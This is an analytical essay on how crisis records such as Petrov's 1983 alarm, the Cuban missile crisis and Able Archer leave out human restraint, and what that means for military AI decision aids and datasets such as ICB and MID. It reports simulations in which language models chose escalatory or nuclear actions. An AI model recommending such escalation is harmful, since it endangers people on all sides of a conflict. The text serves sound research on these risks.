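# Human restraint missing from crisis records, and the limits of those records as a guide for military AI

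## What is missing from crisis history, and why does it matter to a military decision aid?

On September 26, 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had instructions to report any attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that he was never sure the alarm was false and put the odds at 50-50.

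The record of that night shows an alarm, a phone call and no launch, but it cannot show what a Soviet launch order would have caused, or even whether Petrov would have prompted one by reporting an attack. Records of international crises have gaps like this wherever someone held back. They show what leaders and commanders did, and only occasionally what they refused to do.

Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, choose targets and draft plans. If developers train or test this software on the history of crises, it may rate dangerous actions as safer than they are. Whether this happens is an open question, and some evidence counts against it.

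*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from threats to force or from conventional to nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) scored simulated crises on a rough scale that most scholars would accept, though they disagree about finer gradings: de-escalation, posturing, non-violent escalation, violence, and nuclear weapons. *Escalation risk* is the probability that a conflict escalates if someone takes a given action in a given situation. It depends as much on the situation as on the action. Sending a warship through a disputed strait is riskier the day after a collision than in a quiet month.

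A *declined option* is an action that a decision-maker could have taken but did not, often one expected under doctrine or by advisers. Petrov's declined option was to report an attack. A *near miss* is an event that could plausibly have led to nuclear use or major war but did not. Whether an event counts as a near miss therefore depends on a guess about what would have happened next.

A *decision aid* is software that assesses a situation, forecasts outcomes or recommends actions to a human who decides. Military writers usually call it an AI decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six things such a system does: takes in data of all kinds, generates insights suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some steps in carrying out a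 decision, gives everyone a common picture, and connects to existing systems. Most of this has little to do with escalation, but one of the study's examples is a system that points out unusual enemy behavior to a senior commander, assesses the risks and suggests how to reduce or deter them. Such a system needs some estimate of what the other side will do.

### Three ways to learn from the past

An *imitation model* predicts or copies what human decision-makers did. Its builders pair descriptions of past situations with the choices people made, then adjust the model until its predictions match those choices. If the data include crises in which people held back, a model that copies people faithfully will hold back too. But it may copy the choice without the reason. People often act on a *hidden cue*, meaning information that shaped their choice but is not in the record, such as a colleague's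 doubts or a bad feeling about a new machine. Without the cue, the model cannot distinguish situations in which people refused from similar-looking ones in which they went ahead.

An *outcome model* predicts what happens after an action, so it needs examples of actions with their consequences. If people decline an option, there are no consequences of taking it to record. The model must extrapolate from occasions when someone did take the action, or from milder actions, and those occasions may have been unusually safe. Forecasting human reactions is hard even without this problem. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* contrasts predictions based on physical laws with predictions about people, for which analysts lack both accurate models and direct observations. It adds that data about war are scarce and often skewed.

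Most of the recent debate concerns language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that continues text, using billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers gather an enormous collection of writing and cut it into short pieces called tokens. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After a vast number of repetitions, the program, now called a base model, can produce fluent text about almost anything, including war. Developers then adjust it to favor the kind of reply people prefer, typically by training it on examples of good answers and having people compare its replies. A military user can add orders, maps and intelligence reports to the request without changing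 the numbers.

A language model learns from what people wrote rather than from a table of crises and their outcomes, and people have written a great deal about Petrov. Its training text is likely to include famous refusals, the reasons people gave for them and speculation about what might have followed, along with doctrine, memoirs and thrillers. Its behavior also depends on how it is adjusted after training on that text. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, about 7 percent of the actions that an unadjusted version of OpenAI's GPT-4 chose were nuclear, even in a scenario that began with no attack. The adjusted version chose none. These models are old, but both were presumably trained on much the same text, so it is hard to attribute a language model's behavior in a crisis to the text alone.

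### What armed forces use AI for

Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that most military AI systems support decisions rather than make them. The best-documented is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for US forces. It combines intelligence streams and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and that the Pentagon's AI chief credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, using Maven, 20 people in one Army corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also mention Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic decision aids.

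Some of these systems contain commercial language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Maven. They add that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Kenneth Payne of King's College London has run simulated nuclear crises with language models. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

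Planning is one level above targeting. In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered work on AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The memo also sets up one project on AI-enabled simulation and another on deterrence. Under the memo, the department must accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

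AI is also being used in wargames, which are simulations where players' decisions affect what happens in the game. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the US Air Force is using AI tools to explore courses of action for its own side and plans to do the same for the enemy side. Eliahu Niewood, the official in charge of this work, suggested building "personas of commanders and operators". A persona fitted to the recorded decisions of real commanders would be an imitation model as defined above.

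Nuclear command was still off limits to the US military's AI experiments in January 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, which covered a debate on whether that should change. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that AI could process warning data faster and so give a president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, asked what data set anyone would train it on, given that there has been no nuclear war to learn from. Their arguments concern somewhat different tasks. Test launches supply examples for recognizing a missile's flight path, which is largely a matter of physics, but there are no examples for judging what an adversary will do after a strike.

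Much less is public about what these systems learned from, or whether they estimate escalation risk at all. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, say that classification limits their view of the systems in use. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes decision-support AI for nuclear crises as classified and "future-focused", both of which make it hard to study from outside.

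No public evidence shows that any military has a decision aid trained mainly on *crisis datasets*, the coded lists of past crises that political scientists compile. The closest known example is a tool that US commanders in the Pacific built to predict how China would react to American actions. VOA's *US Builds New Software Tool to Predict Actions*, a Reuters story from December 2021, says the tool calculates "strategic friction" from data going back to early 2020 and looks up to four months ahead at actions such as arms sales, naval transits and congressional visits to Taiwan. The Next Web's *The US says it has a tool* (2021) criticized officials for giving little detail about how it works.

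That tool was meant to help its users avoid provoking China by accident. But its data covered less than two years, so it could include Chinese reactions only to what the United States had done in that time. If someone had asked how China would react to a permanent American garrison on Taiwan, there would have been no past reaction to consult, and any answer would have been extrapolated from ship transits and arms sales, which are far less provocative.

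The question is therefore partly about systems that someone may yet build, and the data for building them already exists. The January memo lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among America's main advantages in AI, and orders officials to give developers access to the department's data. For most of those two decades, US forces fought opponents who had no nuclear weapons and little ability to widen the war. An outcome model fitted to that data could learn a lot about strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan and still be badly wrong about a strike on Chinese or Russian forces.

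The missing history also affects how people test today's systems, whatever those systems learned from. Suppose examiners replay a historical crisis and the software recommends an option that the real leaders refused. The examiners can say that the recommendation differed from the leaders' choice, but they can't mark the software's forecast right or wrong, because nobody found out what the option would have led to.

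### The claim, step by step

Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. In past crises, people refused some of the most dangerous options open to them.
2. Their refusals left no record of what those options would have led to.
3. A model learns from what remains, which is mostly the options people took and what followed.
4. So the model rates the refused options as safer than they are.

The history of near misses supports the opening premise at least some of the time, though it is hard to say how often. The point about missing outcomes is nearly true by definition. The claim that a model learns only from the options people took describes an outcome model fairly well but an imitation model poorly. For a language model, the claim is a guess about what the training text contains.

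The argument's conclusion needs the most support, because missing data do not by themselves make an action look safe. A model with no examples of an action could just as easily estimate a high risk, or give a figure too uncertain for a sensible commander to use. The estimate will be too low only if something else is also true. For instance, people may have taken the action mainly when they saw signs, absent from the records, that it would go well, so the recorded cases went better than the refused ones would have. The estimate can also be too high, if nervous leaders passed up options that would have turned out harmless and those harmless cases are missing from the records.

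A rival explanation for why AI might give escalatory advice is the content of the writing it learns from. Rivera and colleagues offered this as an untested hypothesis: scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate, so models that learn from their work may lean the same way. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make the same case at more length and add that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, instead suspect the objectives that game designers give the models, though they say their own runs are too few to settle the matter.

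Under either explanation, a model could recommend a strike, but its forecast would differ. If the cause is missing outcomes, the model underestimates the chance of escalation. If the cause is the large body of writing about escalation, the model might overestimate that chance and still recommend the strike, because so many of its texts treat firmness as the right response to danger. Underestimating the risk of escalation is therefore a separate error from advising it, and an experiment that counts only how often a model attacks can't show whether the model makes both.

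The remedies differ too. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about off-ramps and how to tolerate defeat, which is sensible if skewed writing is the cause. More writing would help a model that lacks outcomes much less, because new writing about 1983 cannot establish how Moscow would have responded to a report of an attack.

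## What did people refuse to do in the best-documented near misses?

Historians have never settled many questions about near misses, including how Moscow would have reacted in 1983. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. They conclude that individuals prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying protocol. They also warn that their list may be incomplete and that other readings of each case are possible. A later Chatham House paper (2022) acknowledges that experts still disagree about whether certain cases were close calls.

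The evidence for a refusal can be very thin. In the first days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to approve preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and Meir said no. No official record of this is public, and Lewis and colleagues rely mainly on a 2008 interview with Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Meir's advisers. According to Azaryahu, Dayan raised the idea as the meeting was ending, after the chief of staff, who would probably have objected, had left. More witnesses or documents support the cases below.

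### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy decided against bombing them and chose a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons from arriving, along with secret diplomacy. Defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon writes in the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* that almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the military chiefs, recommended air strikes. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, instead describes ten days of argument between hawks and doves who never agreed.

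O'Hanlon traces this caution to Kennedy's memories of combat in the Second World War and of the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba a year earlier. Katzenstein puts more weight on fear. Both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to dread a war, even though the United States had 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which on a simple calculation should have made Kennedy bolder.

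Kennedy's case is unusual because later evidence bears on what the option he refused might have led to. At a conference in Havana in 1992, his former defense secretary, Robert McNamara, learned that there had been 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the 10,000 that Washington had assumed. They also had short-range nuclear weapons, which the local commander controlled for several days. McNamara then put the chance of nuclear war after an American invasion at 99 percent. Katzenstein treats the number as false precision, and it concerns an invasion rather than air strikes alone. Still, anyone forecasting from American intelligence in 1962 would have rated an invasion as much safer than it was. That error would have come from bad intelligence about Soviet forces, not from missing records of restraint.

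On October 27, a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed days earlier that they would probably respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy put the strike off. The next morning Khrushchev accepted a settlement, so nobody learned how Soviet forces would have responded to the strike.

Publicly, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States agreed not to invade. Kennedy also promised privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. A model trained only on the public terms would overstate the role of American firmness, because it would miss the concession that helped produce the result, and it might then recommend firmness too readily.

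To enforce the quarantine, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that signal a submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signals, but Lewis and colleagues report that nobody told the submarine commanders. One submarine, B-59, carried at least one nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had orders to use it if depth charges ruptured the hull or if the boat came under fire on the surface, but three senior officers had to agree first.

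Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who ran the boat's radio intercept team, said the depth charges enraged Savitsky, who wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's version, Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it, perhaps with help from the political officer.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave a different account, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. According to Ketov, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew in low with searchlights and fired their cannon. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than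 attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov was not aboard, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, and his only known public account, a 1997 talk, fits the surface version. But he left out his own role and avoided the word "nuclear" except when referring to a newspaper headline. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident. A Russian journalist revealed it in 1995, and it became widely known only after a 2002 conference in Havana.

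If Ketov was right, the outcome that people usually credit to Arkhipov was due partly to a blocked stairway and otherwise to American signals that Arkhipov could see from the tower. A log that recorded only that aircraft fired near the boat and that the boat stayed on the surface would leave out those signals.

The record can also make people look more aggressive than they were. On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes. According to Lewis and colleagues, he did so mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for reluctance. Without Shumkov's explanation, the order would look like a step toward nuclear war.

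Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone held back. On the same day, a second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and Soviet fighters went after it. Katzenstein writes that the fighters held their fire at the last moment because the U-2 corrected its course. Lewis and colleagues write that the fighters followed it for 300 miles until they had to refuel.

### Autumn 1983

Petrov was never certain, but he had good reasons to doubt the alarm. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that he was trained to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that neither radar nor telescopes confirmed a launch. Katzenstein adds that the alerts had passed the system's checks suspiciously well, and that Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. The episode stayed secret until the 1990s.

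What Petrov refused to do is harder to establish. His job was to monitor and report, not to advise on a response, although O'Hanlon describes him as declining to recommend retaliation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and that several higher command centers would have assessed it. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he said. In Podvig's account, Soviet leaders would at first have issued at most a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the order itself after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

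However, the National Security Archive (2025) has published a CIA paper that it reads as confirming that the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's missiles land. The paper draws heavily on Warsaw Pact military writings, which may describe what officers wanted to be able to do rather than what they could have done in September 1983. Podvig's account of the procedure is more specific, and it suggests that the popular story is overstated. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would treat a confirmed alarm.

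One case gives a rough idea of what happens when somebody passes on a false warning. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for an imminent Soviet attack, which was two phone calls a minute apart with three short breaths in each. In November 1962, after his arrest, the signal came. Lewis and colleagues report that the British intelligence chief in Moscow, Gervase Cowell, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and kept the warning to himself. The CIA's contact also received the warning, but reported it. Superiors made further checks, and the main consequence was that the Soviet Union expelled an American diplomat. This is only a single case, and a phone call from a spy is different from a satellite alarm, but it suggests that an option someone declined may have been fairly harmless.

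Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practiced the release of nuclear weapons. American intelligence noticed that some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe had gone on unusual alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the real readiness of American aircraft in response. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) quotes his account, in which his commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the alert level and Perroots answered that there was not enough evidence to justify it.

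O'Hanlon credits Perroots with realizing what was going on. A presidential advisory board that investigated the episode in 1990 was less flattering, calling the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Its report, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), found that the officers had acted on instinct because nobody had given them guidance on how Soviet military thinking had changed. Two senior CIA officials, responding to Perroots's later warning about the case, wrote that without better intelligence another officer might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences.

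Historians dispute how alarmed Moscow was. The board, which had access to all the American intelligence files, reported that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. It also reported that they had grounded nearly all flights from November 4 to 10, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. It concluded that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike.

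Miles argues from Eastern European archives and interviews that the Soviet leadership knew it was watching an exercise. An East German military report outlined the scenario in advance and described the nuclear phase as part of the exercise's purpose. Soviet officers listened in on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. Several Soviet generals later said that nobody had expected an attack. Miles also cites the reasoning in a 1984 American estimate that a leadership expecting nuclear war would have alerted more than a few air units.

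These two accounts are partly compatible, since air commanders in East Germany and Poland could have been nervous while the General Staff in Moscow was calm. Miles has the better sources on what the leadership believed. But if Perroots had advised an American alert, the reactions of local commanders would have mattered too, and the board worried most about those.

Perroots wrote his account in January 1989, shortly before he retired, and the State Department published it in 2021 in its official history of American foreign policy. According to the National Security Archive, the department had deleted the account and the CIA's response, 15 pages in total, by November 2025. A dataset built from the current edition would therefore lack the clearest first-hand account of what Perroots advised.

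### Brasstacks and the Norwegian rocket

In 1986 and 1987, India held an exercise called Brasstacks, with 400,000 troops within 100 miles of the border with Pakistan. India did not fully notify Pakistan, which responded with exercises of its own. Pakistan had not yet declared itself a nuclear power, and neither side made an explicit nuclear threat. Lewis and colleagues see reason to believe that India's army chief, General K. Sundarji, hoped to provoke a war in which India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear program. Other historians dispute this.

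Military leaders debated Pakistan's troop movements for two weeks before they told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi how serious the situation had become. Gandhi fully briefed the press on the exercise, and in January 1987 the American ambassador helped arrange a settlement. These events include no obvious refusal. If Sundarji did want a war, Gandhi avoided it without anyone formally proposing it, so even a complete archive might not contain a rejected plan.

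On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a rocket that looked much like an American submarine-launched missile. Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia by letter a month before, but the warning evidently never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase from which he could authorize a nuclear strike. He and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, stayed on the phone for several minutes, following the rocket's path until they could see it would land outside Russia. Kolesnikov spoke to the press about the launch the same day.

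Katzenstein leaves open whether Yeltsin decided against a strike or had too little time to open the briefcase. Lewis and colleagues say that the warning system worked properly apart from mistaking one rocket for another. On either account, Yeltsin showed restraint largely by waiting for tracking data, and a well-designed decision aid could also have advised him to wait.

### False alarms that other sensors exposed

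Data from other sensors played an even larger part in ending two American false alarms. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed Soviet missiles on their way. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow fed its data into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. But radars and satellites detected no missiles, and the alarm ended.

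On June 3, 1980, NORAD's computers sent warnings of 2, and then 200, incoming submarine-launched missiles. Engineers later blamed a 46-cent chip, which had apparently replaced some of the 0s in a routine message with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack. In a later call, the assistant put the number of missiles at 2,200. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, recounted that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates placed the call in November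 1979, while Kimball (2019) and Lewis and colleagues place it in June 1980. If Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation and stopped because other warning systems contradicted the alarm.

Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, credited "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data from the warning systems. They mattered because somebody had to compare the readings and call off the alert. But their reason for calling it off was in the data, unlike what Arkhipov saw from the tower, so a programmer could turn it into a rule to distrust any warning that no independent sensor confirms.

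Such a rule has limits, because sensors also make mistakes. In October 1979, an Oregon radar registered an incoming object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

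### Would software trained on doctrine have escalated?

O'Hanlon draws a lesson for AI from Cuba, Petrov and Able Archer. He imagines a Cold War AI system trained on the ideas, doctrines and procedures of the day, perhaps through many imaginary scenarios, and trusted by leaders to decide on nuclear use. In 1962, American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out warheads in Cuba, so a system following doctrine might have treated destroying the missile sites as the cautious choice. In September 1983, it might have interpreted the five reported missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. During Able Archer, it would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

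The argument is strongest for Cuba. The military chiefs wanted air strikes, and Kennedy refused them because of his own experience and fears rather than doctrine.

The argument that software would have lacked the human's restraint is weaker in Petrov's case. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to be massive, and this was one of his main reasons for disbelieving the alarm. Software that had learned Soviet doctrine would have applied the same expectation. Whether it would have overridden a satellite system that reported "high reliability" depends on how its designers had set it to weigh that report against the expectation.

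In the Able Archer case, the presidential board found that American officers had no guidance on the matter, so it is unclear what doctrine a machine would have followed. The CIA officials worried that another officer might have raised the alert, which gives O'Hanlon some support, although an alert is well short of a launch.

A more basic difficulty is that doctrine describes what an organization plans to do, whereas the people in these cases mostly checked, waited and asked questions. Podvig says that false alarms were relatively common in the Soviet system and that it had established procedures for verifying them. An imitation model trained on how Soviet officers had handled those alarms might well have learned to treat a new one as a probable error. O'Hanlon's argument therefore applies to software trained on doctrine, but not necessarily to software trained on what people did in crises.

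Restraint usually did not mean disobedience. Kennedy had the authority to overrule his advisers. The rules on B-59 required three officers to agree, so Arkhipov was acting within procedure if he objected. Perroots was answering a question from his commander. Cowell, who did not pass on Penkovsky's warning, broke the rules more plainly than any of them. Petrov's case is arguable because his instructions were to report an attack, and he had decided that there wasn't one.

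O'Hanlon concedes that a very good AI might have found restraint warranted, perhaps more reliably than some humans, and says it would be unwise to assume that people will always hold back. He concludes that leaders should never let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. That conclusion is much easier to defend than a prediction about what an AI adviser would have recommended in 1962 or 1983.

### The cases compared

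| Case | Declined option | What favored it | Who held back, and why | When it became public | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Air strikes on the missile sites | Military chiefs and other advisers | Kennedy, from fear of a wider war and distrust of military plans | At the time; the Turkish concession stayed private | How united the advisers were |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba, October 27, 1962 | Bombing the missile site responsible | A response discussed in advance | Kennedy, who put the strike off; a settlement came the next day | Shootdown at the time; deliberations later | How Soviet forces would have reacted |
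| Submarine B-59, October 27, 1962 | Firing a nuclear torpedo | Orders covering an attack on the submarine | Arkhipov, who in one version saw that the Americans were signaling | 1995, and widely in 2002 | Whether it happened underwater or on the surface, and how far the order got |
| Brasstacks, 1986–87 | War with Pakistan | Possibly India's army chief | Gandhi, who saw the danger of escalation; American mediation helped | Exercise at the time; internal disputes later | Whether Sundarji wanted a war |
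| Petrov, September 1983 | Confirming the alarm as an attack | Instructions to report any attack | Petrov, because five missiles were too few and nothing confirmed them | 1990s | Whether a confirmed alarm could have led to a launch |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Raising the real American alert level | Unusual Soviet alert; no clear guidance | Perroots, who advised that the evidence was insufficient | Board report in 2015; his own account in 2021 | How alarmed Moscow was |
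| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Authorizing a nuclear strike | A radar track like that of an American missile | Yeltsin, who waited for tracking data | Launch the same day; details later | Whether he made a decision at all |
| NORAD alarms, 1979 and 1980 (contrast) | Retaliating, or going further on alert | False reports of a Soviet attack | Officers who found that other sensors showed nothing | 1979 alarm within days; many documents in 2012 | Date of Brzezinski's call; how good the safeguards were |

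## What do crisis datasets record, and what do they leave out?

To compare many crises at once, political scientists reduce each one to a row of codes. The two standard datasets are International Crisis Behavior (ICB) and Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID). Anyone building an outcome model of escalation would probably start with one of them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has already drawn on both for the scenarios it uses to test language models.

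### International Crisis Behavior

ICB defines a crisis partly by what leaders believed at the time. The codebook for an earlier edition, Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (2003), requires that a state's highest-level decision-makers believed that something threatened the state's basic values, that time to respond was limited, and that military hostilities were likely. It also requires a worsening clash between at least two adversaries that challenges the structure of an international system, which can be a regional one. The current edition, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. One file has a row for each crisis, and another has a row for each of the 1,131 "crisis actors", the states whose leaders held those beliefs.

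Coders use leaders' diaries, memoirs and speeches to work out when a crisis began. They then record what triggered it, how grave the threat was, how states responded, how much violence there was and how it ended. They code the response on an eight-step scale of "crisis management techniques" that begins with negotiation and ends with violence. Threats and military maneuvers are at step six. In the row for the whole crisis, coders enter the highest step that any state reached, so if one government negotiates while the other attacks, they enter "violence". The negotiating government's conduct appears only in the file on individual states.

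ICB has several variables for a crisis's outcome. One records whether every party clearly won or lost, and another records whether the crisis ended in a formal agreement, a tacit understanding, a unilateral act or something else. A model builder could easily misread the variable called "escalation or reduction of tension", because it only records whether the same adversaries had another crisis within five years. The violence variable, which has four levels from none to full-scale war, is much closer to what most people mean by escalation.

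Many of ICB's crises ended without fighting, but the data don't record why. In April 1973, Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the crisis subsided by late June. The violence codes would be the same whether Egypt's leaders had called off an attack or had never planned one for that spring.

### Militarized Interstate Disputes

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, or MID, defines disputes by actions rather than beliefs. It covers 1816 to 2014 and counts a case as a dispute if one state threatened, displayed or used force "explicitly directed" at another state's government, forces, property or territory. Separate files list the disputes, their participants and, from 1993 on, the incidents within each dispute.

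Coders rate disputes on five hostility levels: no militarized action, a threat of force, a display of force, a use of force, and war. Several uses of force can add up to a war even if no single incident was a war. The levels are broad, and their order is sometimes surprising. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2023) uses the same scale and puts a nuclear alert at level 3, below a blockade at level 4.

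Scholars also disagree about which disputes belong in the data. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little recommend removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total, because they don't meet the project's own criteria. For 19 of these, they found no source that supported the original entry.

### ICBe, a dataset of events

A single row records little about the order in which things happened. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) tried to recover that order from the short narratives that ICB's scholars wrote about each crisis. Coders read 471 narratives and marked up to three events in each sentence. They labeled each event as a thought, a statement or an action, and noted whether it raised or lowered aggression. Most narratives had two expert coders and two student coders. The team generally kept a label only if at least one expert and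 a majority of either group had chosen it. This produced 18,783 events.

ICBe's thought labels come closer to recording deliberation than anything in ICB's or MID's main files. They cover the start and end of a crisis, desires and fears, aims, judgments of victory or defeat, and discovering something or becoming convinced of it. A coder could record that Kennedy feared a war, but ICBe has no label for an option that a leader considered and turned down. Its "reject" label is for statements in which one party responds to something that has already happened.

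Adding a label for refused options would help only a little, because the narratives rarely describe deliberation. The supplement to the published version of *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) gives counts of the verbs in the narratives. "Consider", meaning to weigh something up, appears 39 times, or about once in every 12 narratives. "Decide", meaning to reach a decision, appears 38 times, and "escalate" appears 131 times. These counts are rough because software assigned the meanings, sometimes oddly, as when it labelled "dispatch" as "kill without delay".

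CAMEO, a scheme that software uses to code news reports, has a code for "consider policy option". Schrodt's *CAMEO Scale* lists it under public statements and scores it zero, meaning neither hostile nor cooperative. The code would apply to a government that announces it is considering a strike, but not to a president who privately decides against one, because there would be no report to code.

| | ICB | MID | ICBe |
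|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1918–2021 | 1816–2014 | 1918–2017 |
| Size | 512 crises | About 2,500 disputes | 18,783 events in 471 crises |
| Rule for inclusion | Leaders saw a threat, limited time and likely hostilities | A state threatened, displayed or used force against another | A sentence in an ICB narrative described an event |
| What a row describes | A crisis, or one state in a crisis | A dispute, a participant or an incident | A thought, statement or action |
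| Measure of escalation | Four levels of violence | Five hostility levels | Whether the event raised or lowered aggression |

### How two near misses look as data

Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook names two of the near misses, Cuba in 1962 and Able Archer in 1983, as cases. Brasstacks also fits their rule for what counts as a case, and the triggers they list include war games.

As Douglass and colleagues point out, MID reduces the Cuban crisis to "a blockade, a show of force, and a stalemate". The blockade is Kennedy's quarantine, which counts as a use of force (level 4). The air strikes he rejected would have received the same score unless they had led to war. A model that measured escalation by hostility level would therefore not distinguish the option Kennedy chose from the one he rejected. The summary also omits the events aboard B-59 and Kennedy's decision not to bomb the missile site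 after the U-2 was shot down, though both were part of the same dispute.

More detailed data recover some of this. ICBe's labels can be nested, which Douglass and colleagues illustrate with an offer to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba in exchange for the removal of American missiles from Turkey, the concession that Washington kept private. They also compiled 51 details of the Cuban crisis that recurred across 2,020 documents. ICB's narrative included 17 of them. Its narrative of the 2014 crisis over Crimea and the Donbas included a larger share, 23 of 30.

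The ICB codebook gives the form of outcome for Able Archer as "crisis faded", because the crisis ended when NATO's exercise did, on November 11. The violence codes must be "none", since nobody fought. Other variables cover the trigger, the gravity of the threat and the number of states involved, but none records Perroots's advice against raising the American alert level. An outcome model fitted to this row would have an example of a nuclear exercise that alarmed the other side and then ended harmlessly, but no information about what an American alert might have done.

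The row may not belong in ICB. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes that the exercise caused a war scare. If Soviet leaders knew they were watching an exercise, they did not hold the beliefs that ICB requires, and the row makes the exercise look more dangerous than it was.

### Four ways that restraint drops out

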